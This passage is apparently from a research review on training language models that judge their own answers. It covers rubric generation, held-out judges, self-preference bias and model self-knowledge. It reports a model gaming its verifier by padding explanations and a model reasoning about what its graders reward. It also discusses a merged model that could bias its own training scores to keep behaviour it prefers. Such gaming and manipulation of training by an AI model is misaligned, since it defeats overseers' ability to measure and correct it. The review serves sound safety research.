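limited to values between −1 and 1. A rubric that both answers satisfy equally well gives $m=0$ and earns nothing. One that reverses the original order earns a negative reward.

The original order comes from the small judge, and nothing outside the system checks that judge's preferences. If the judge ranked the worse answer higher, training rewards the model for writing rubrics that confirm the mistake.

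The generator averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. It averaged 70.1% with fixed rubrics written by an untrained Qwen3-8B and 71.0% with fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1. Better rubrics probably explain only part of the difference, because RACE also leaves out groups of answers with nearly identical scores when it updates the generator. Without this filter, the generator averaged 70.8%, only 0.7 points more than with Qwen3-8B's fixed rubrics.

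Scores also bunched near the top when the scorer was frozen. In about a quarter of the groups, all eight answers got exactly the same score, and this fraction stayed roughly constant during training. In more than 95% of these tied groups, every score was at least 0.8. When training instead alternated between answers and rubrics on a fixed schedule, the share of groups with identical scores rose to 44% by step 1,000.

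Training with a fully separate judge worked much worse in the same comparison. The generator trained with Skywork-RM-V2, a reward model that outputs a single number, averaged 63.5% on the eight benchmarks, the lowest result. Yet Skywork was right 86.4% of the time on RewardBench 2, a standard test for judges, while RACE's rubrics with the small judge reached only 49.2%. The judge that did better on a fixed test was again the worse trainer, as in Raychev and colleagues' comparison of reasoning and immediate-verdict judges.

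### Sharing weights with a role that doesn't judge

Few experiments train two roles both with shared and with separate weights. Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026) did so in *CoEvo*, but the second role in their system writes problems instead of judging answers. They trained Qwen3-8B to trace effects back to their causes in ventilation equipment faults, medical diagnosis and legal reasoning. A rule engine, a program containing expert knowledge of the field, checks each step.

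In the role of problem writer, the model starts from a cause and works forward to its effects. As the solver, it sees the effects and works back. A solution counts as correct only if it reaches the right conclusion and every step that the engine can check is valid. On equipment faults, the researchers tried several changes to the system:

| Version | Correct solutions |
|---|---|
| Shared weights, rule engine as judge | 92.7% |
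| Separate weights for writing and solving problems | 89.1% |
| A learned judge of individual steps replaces the rule engine | 88.3% |
| Votes among the model's own attempts replace the rule engine | 78.8% |

In CoEvo, sharing weights between the two roles added 3.6 points. This is probably because both roles use the same causal links in opposite directions, so practice at one helps with the other. The result is some evidence for sharing weights when two tasks draw on the same knowledge. It doesn't show that a judge should share weights with the generator, because CoEvo's rule engine keeps the shared weights from influencing their own reward.

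The choice of judge made a bigger difference than the choice of weights. Replacing the rule engine with a vote lowered performance by 13.9 points, while replacing it with the learned judge lowered it by 4.4. The vote may have done worse partly because the model's attempts often agree on the same wrong step. Zhang and colleagues had the engine check matched steps on which the attempts agreed, and 7–11% were wrong. Steps on which the attempts disagreed were wrong more than 40% of the time. Disagreement between attempts is therefore a good sign of a likely error, but a vote is a poor way to decide which step is right.

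### Checking with a judge kept out of training

CoEvo's rule engine both supplies the reward and helps measure the result, so the model could score well by learning the engine's particular rules. The researchers therefore graded the same medical test answers with a second engine, based on a different medical knowledge base. The share of correct solutions changed by only 1.1 points, and the two engines agreed on 91.4% of verdicts. Human experts who didn't know which method had produced a solution agreed with the original scoring about 90% of the time. The model's success evidently doesn't depend much on the particular rules of the engine used to train it.

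Chen and colleagues made a similar check on RACE. They gave its rubrics to GPT-5.4, which had played no part in training, and compared them with rubrics from EvoLM, an earlier method that switches between training answers and rubrics on a fixed schedule:

| Accuracy | RACE's rubrics | EvoLM's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, training judge | 35.0% | 32.2% |
| JudgeBench, GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 57.9% |
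| RewardBench 2, training judge | 49.2% | 46.0% |
| RewardBench 2, GPT-5.4 | 65.7% | 63.4% |

RACE's rubrics were better with both judges, so the model had not merely learned wording that suits the small judge. GPT-5.4 was much more accurate than the small judge with the same rubrics, which suggests that the small judge was a weak point in training. This test covers only the rubrics, so it doesn't show whether the generator learned to write answers that the small judge overrates.

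A held-out judge, one kept out of training, is most useful when developers follow its scores throughout a run. If the training reward rises while the held-out score stalls or falls, the generator is probably exploiting the training judge. The held-out judge must also be able to detect the flaw being exploited. A model related to the training judge may miss it for the reasons that Lu and colleagues found, and a judge with a similar rubric may miss it too.

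*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robots and identifies three ways to test a verifier: its agreement with human labels, the performance of the model it trains, and its behaviour under reward hacking. The survey also finds that the verdicts that are easiest to obtain tend to reveal the least about task success. Signals a model computes about itself are the extreme case, since they take almost no extra work to obtain but measure success only indirectly.

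Even an exact check can hide a problem if it combines different qualities in one number. Arunkumar and colleagues took the model that had learned to game its verifier by padding its explanations and tested it on real access-control policies it hadn't seen before, where it still cited nearly every feature. Its recall was 0.965, but its precision of 0.702 tied for the lowest of the models tested. Because the real decisions in this test favoured broad citation, its combined score of 0.779 was the highest, and anyone comparing only the combined scores would have chosen it.

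## What a model must represent about itself to judge its own work

Benchmark scores can show whether sharing weights with the judge improves the generator's answers, but not what else the generator learns as a result. Because a merged model is also trained to judge, it may learn things about itself and how its answers are graded that it would not learn if the judge were a separate model.

At least five abilities could be involved, and a model can have some of them without the others:

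- judging a text whose author the prompt doesn't name
- recognising a text as its own
- predicting whether its own answer will succeed
- knowing the standard that the judge applies
- knowing that it is in training

Here, saying that a model "knows" something means only that the information is available to the model and affects its output. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) uses "self" in a similarly limited sense, without claiming that a model has any notion of itself.

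| System | What judging requires | Extra information from the prompt or training |
|---|---|---|
| GenRM | Judging a text | None about itself |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models and Meta-Rewarding | Judging a text | The rubric, from practice at judging |
| URPO | Judging a text | What people prefer, from ranked examples |
| SPARK | Judging a text | None about itself; the standard is whether the answer is right |
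| LaSeR | Predicting whether the answer it has just written is right | The same as for SPARK |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Judging a text, and predicting the verifier's score for its own proof | The full rubric, in the prompt for writing proofs |
| Kimi K2 | Judging a text | The rubrics, when it acts as critic |
| Soft-SVeRL | Judging a text | Little, since the user's instruction already states the requirements |
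| Majority vote | None of the five; a program counts matching answers | None |
| Zhong's 60 runs | Giving its own answer a number | In half the runs, a statement that it is in training |

None of these systems requires a model to recognise its own text. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the verification prompt refers to "a solution" without mentioning who wrote it, so the model can check its own proofs as it would check anyone else's. When the generator writes a proof and assesses it in the same response, the prompt identifies the proof as the generator's own.

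### Predicting its own accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) tested what models learn when they are trained to tell when they are wrong. The study used ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without written reasoning, so success depended mostly on what they already knew.

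The researchers compared a model's confidence with two properties of its answers. If $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to option $j$ out of $M$, then

$$\text{accuracy}=p_{\text{correct}},\qquad \text{consistency}=1-\frac{-\sum_j p_j\log p_j}{\log M}.$$

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 if it always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the likeliest option is correct, but its accuracy is 97% if that option is correct and 1% if it isn't.

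The researchers first asked each model to state its chance of answering a question correctly. These estimates were almost unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. The researchers then trained a small set of added weights and a readout of the model's internal activity to predict the original model's accuracy before it answered. The correlation rose to 0.73 on topics held back from training.

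The predictions suggest substantial self-knowledge, although they tracked the consistency of the model's answers more closely on some questions and their accuracy more closely on others. On unfamiliar medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and the model was far too confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. In arithmetic, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test consisted of easy multiplication, and the training data included harder multiplication and other easy problems, so the model had seen how it performed on very similar questions.

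Testing every trained model on every dataset supported this explanation. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy in arithmetic but consistency in science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency everywhere, including arithmetic. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as questions became less similar to the training data. Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training.

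Yax and colleagues call the general signal "first-person" metacognition, because the model detects how settled its own answer is. They call the local one "third-person", because the model learns how accurate it has been on familiar topics, much as an outside observer could. When they took the readout from the middle of the network instead of the end, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. So the model wasn't simply copying the answer probabilities from its final layer.

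This kind of training creates some self-knowledge, but not a general ability to notice confident mistakes. This also weakens one argument for merging the generator and the judge, because a separate judge could learn the generator's record on familiar topics from the same examples. Consistency might depend on access to the generator's internal state, but developers can also measure it by sampling several answers. A merged judge may get this signal with less computation, but if it relies on it, it will reward wrong answers that the model repeats, as majority voting does.

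The experiment doesn't settle how far this applies to merged judges. The added weights left the model unable to answer questions, so the predictor was in effect a separate model built on the generator. The predictor was also never given an answer to check, whereas a judge that reads a solution can find a mistake by redoing a calculation. Larger models may also do better. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* reports that frontier models released since early 2024 can make some use of their own confidence and anticipate their own answers, although these abilities have limited resolution and depend on context.

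### Whether models recognise their own text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than they deserve. One explanation is that the judge recognises them. Panickssery and colleagues tested this with news summaries written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. GPT-4 correctly picked its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on examples from 500 articles.

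The researchers then fine-tuned models to different levels of recognition and found that self-preference rose linearly with recognition. They noted that this correlation didn't prove recognition was the cause. In another test, they labelled each summary with its author, then swapped the labels. On one of two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary with their own label, regardless of who had written it. On the other dataset, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

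Later work casts doubt on how well models recognise their own text without special training. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models single texts and asked which of the ten had written each one. The models were right about 10 to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Only four or five models ever named themselves, depending on the length of the texts, and for the longer texts 97.7% of all answers named a GPT or Claude model. Identifying the author of a single text is harder than choosing between two texts, which may explain part of the difference from GPT-4's earlier result.

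Models may still carry internal information about authorship. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes an experiment where researchers found a direction in the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that was linked to recognising its own text. They could make the model claim or deny having written a text by adjusting its activity along that direction.

### Whether recognition causes the preference

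Much of the apparent bias of models toward their own answers may not exist. A good model can prefer its own answers simply because they are better, and *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) objects that many early studies compared judges that were rating different sets of rivals. Looking only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse rules out better quality as the reason for its preference. But if the judge got the question wrong, it probably finds the question hard, so its vote may be close to a guess.

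Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for this. When a judge's answer had lost to a better one, they replaced it with a losing answer from another model and asked the judge again. They counted only the extra votes the judge gave its own answer as self-preference. In 37,448 comparisons that repeated earlier experiments, the control accounted for 89.6% of the effect.

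On the news summaries, no self-preference remained. In one of the two datasets, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average probability of 49% of being the better one, and gave comparable summaries by other models about 67%. Some larger models still favoured their own answers on other tasks. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62% of being the better one, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers.

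The best evidence that recognition contributes to self-preference comes from changing the text. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models judge pairs of answers about long passages. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, the correlation between recognizing its own answer and preferring it was 0.63. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms reduced both recognition and preference. Other judges reacted much less to the same changes, so lower answer quality can't explain most of the effect.

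Recognition and self-preference both increased when the researchers had each judge rewrite the rival's answer in the judge's own words. This should have removed any difference in style, and the researchers had expected the stronger change to help more. Without a style difference to go on, the judge apparently picked the answer it agreed with, both when asked which was better and when asked which was its own. Agreement could therefore produce part of the correlation that researchers had taken as a sign of recognition.

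In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200. The same models then rated the selections. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection with 50.7% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. But when the judges weren't told the source, self-preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

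Selections were labelled as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whoever had made the selection. It also raised overall scores for research proposals, but lowered their feasibility scores. Telling a judge that a text is its own can therefore make the judge prefer that text, even when it couldn't have recognised it.

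*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that recognition isn't the main reason newer models favour their own answers in ordinary use. Eight models from four companies answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each ranked all eight answers to every question. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Naming the model that wrote each answer reduced this gap by 0.09 places, whereas a bias based on recognition should have grown.

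These results are compatible if a label affects a judge only when the judge connects it with itself. The phrase "your own" makes the connection explicit, but a model's name may not, since many of the models Bai and colleagues tested never named themselves. The rest of the medical bias probably comes from the answers' style or content. A model that recommends a treatment when answering is likely to approve of it when judging.

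Clear criteria don't remove the problem either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether answers met requirements that a program could check. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass code that had failed a test when GPT-5 had written the code as when an unrelated model had. Such errors were rare, since 97% of its verdicts overall were correct. On IFEval, the instruction-following test used in *Soft-SVeRL*, the bias was smaller and was statistically clear for only two of 12 judges. Asking about one requirement at a time, as *Soft-SVeRL* does, led to slightly more bias than asking about all of them together.

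Recognition can thus add to self-preference, but a merged judge can overrate its own answers without recognizing them. Hiding the author would address only the bias that depends on recognition. The judge would still accept errors that follow from its own beliefs, and so would a frozen copy with separate weights. In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, a vote among different models reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

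The effect of labels may also help explain why DeepSeekMath-V2's generator at first overrated its proofs. The prompt presented the proofs as the generator's own work, while the verifier received a proof with no named author.

### Knowing the grading standard

Shao and colleagues write that they make the model "explicitly aware of its reward function". The generator's prompt contains the verifier's rubric, but not the reward formula or the weights that balance proof quality against honesty.

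One concern is that a generator that represents the judging standard can tailor its answers to it. If the standard differs from what users want, those answers can meet it without doing the task well. Training one model for both roles can have this effect even if the rubric appears only in the judging prompt, because training on judging changes the weights the model also uses to write answers. A model that reasons before answering could draft an answer, judge it in its reasoning, and revise it until it predicts a high score.

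One reply is that separating the generator from the judge keeps the standard secret only for a while. A score with three levels carries at most $\log_2 3\approx1.6$ bits, so one score reveals little, but a training run contains many thousands. In experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues, the model that learned to pad its explanations did so against a separate, frozen verifier. OpenAI also reports that, by the end of reinforcement learning to improve capabilities, a model sometimes reasoned at length about what its graders would reward. It could guess wrong, for example by correctly identifying a test of alignment but concluding that the rewarded behaviour was to follow every instruction. A generator that has to guess the standard may therefore aim at something worse than the real one.

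A generator also benefits from learning the standard used to judge its answers. DeepSeekMath-V2's rubric gives no credit for citing a published result in place of a proof unless the solution also proves that result. A generator that has learned this rule can add the missing proof before it finishes. Honest self-assessment lets it pick out its better attempts and warn users about flaws it couldn't fix.

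The disagreement is easier to resolve if we separate the written standard from the judge's mistakes. A rubric that asks for a complete and rigorous proof is close to what mathematicians want, so aiming at it does little harm. The risk is that the generator learns which incomplete proofs the judge accepts. It can't learn this from the rubric, but it might if it shares weights with the judge, because a generator that judges its drafts as the judge would can find out which flaws the judge misses. A direct test would train two generators, only one of which had practised judging, against the same frozen judge and compare how far each one's reward rose above the true quality of its answers.

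### Knowing that it is in training

A model can judge an answer without knowing that its verdict will change its weights. A merged model that did know could choose its scores to reinforce the behaviour it wanted to keep, which an ordinary generator can't do. Zhong's prompt described this opportunity in half the runs, but the other half also produced widely different models, so the variety didn't depend on the model being told.

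It can be hard to tell what a model believes about its situation. OpenAI found it difficult to determine even whether a model thought it was in training, because of the model's elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards.
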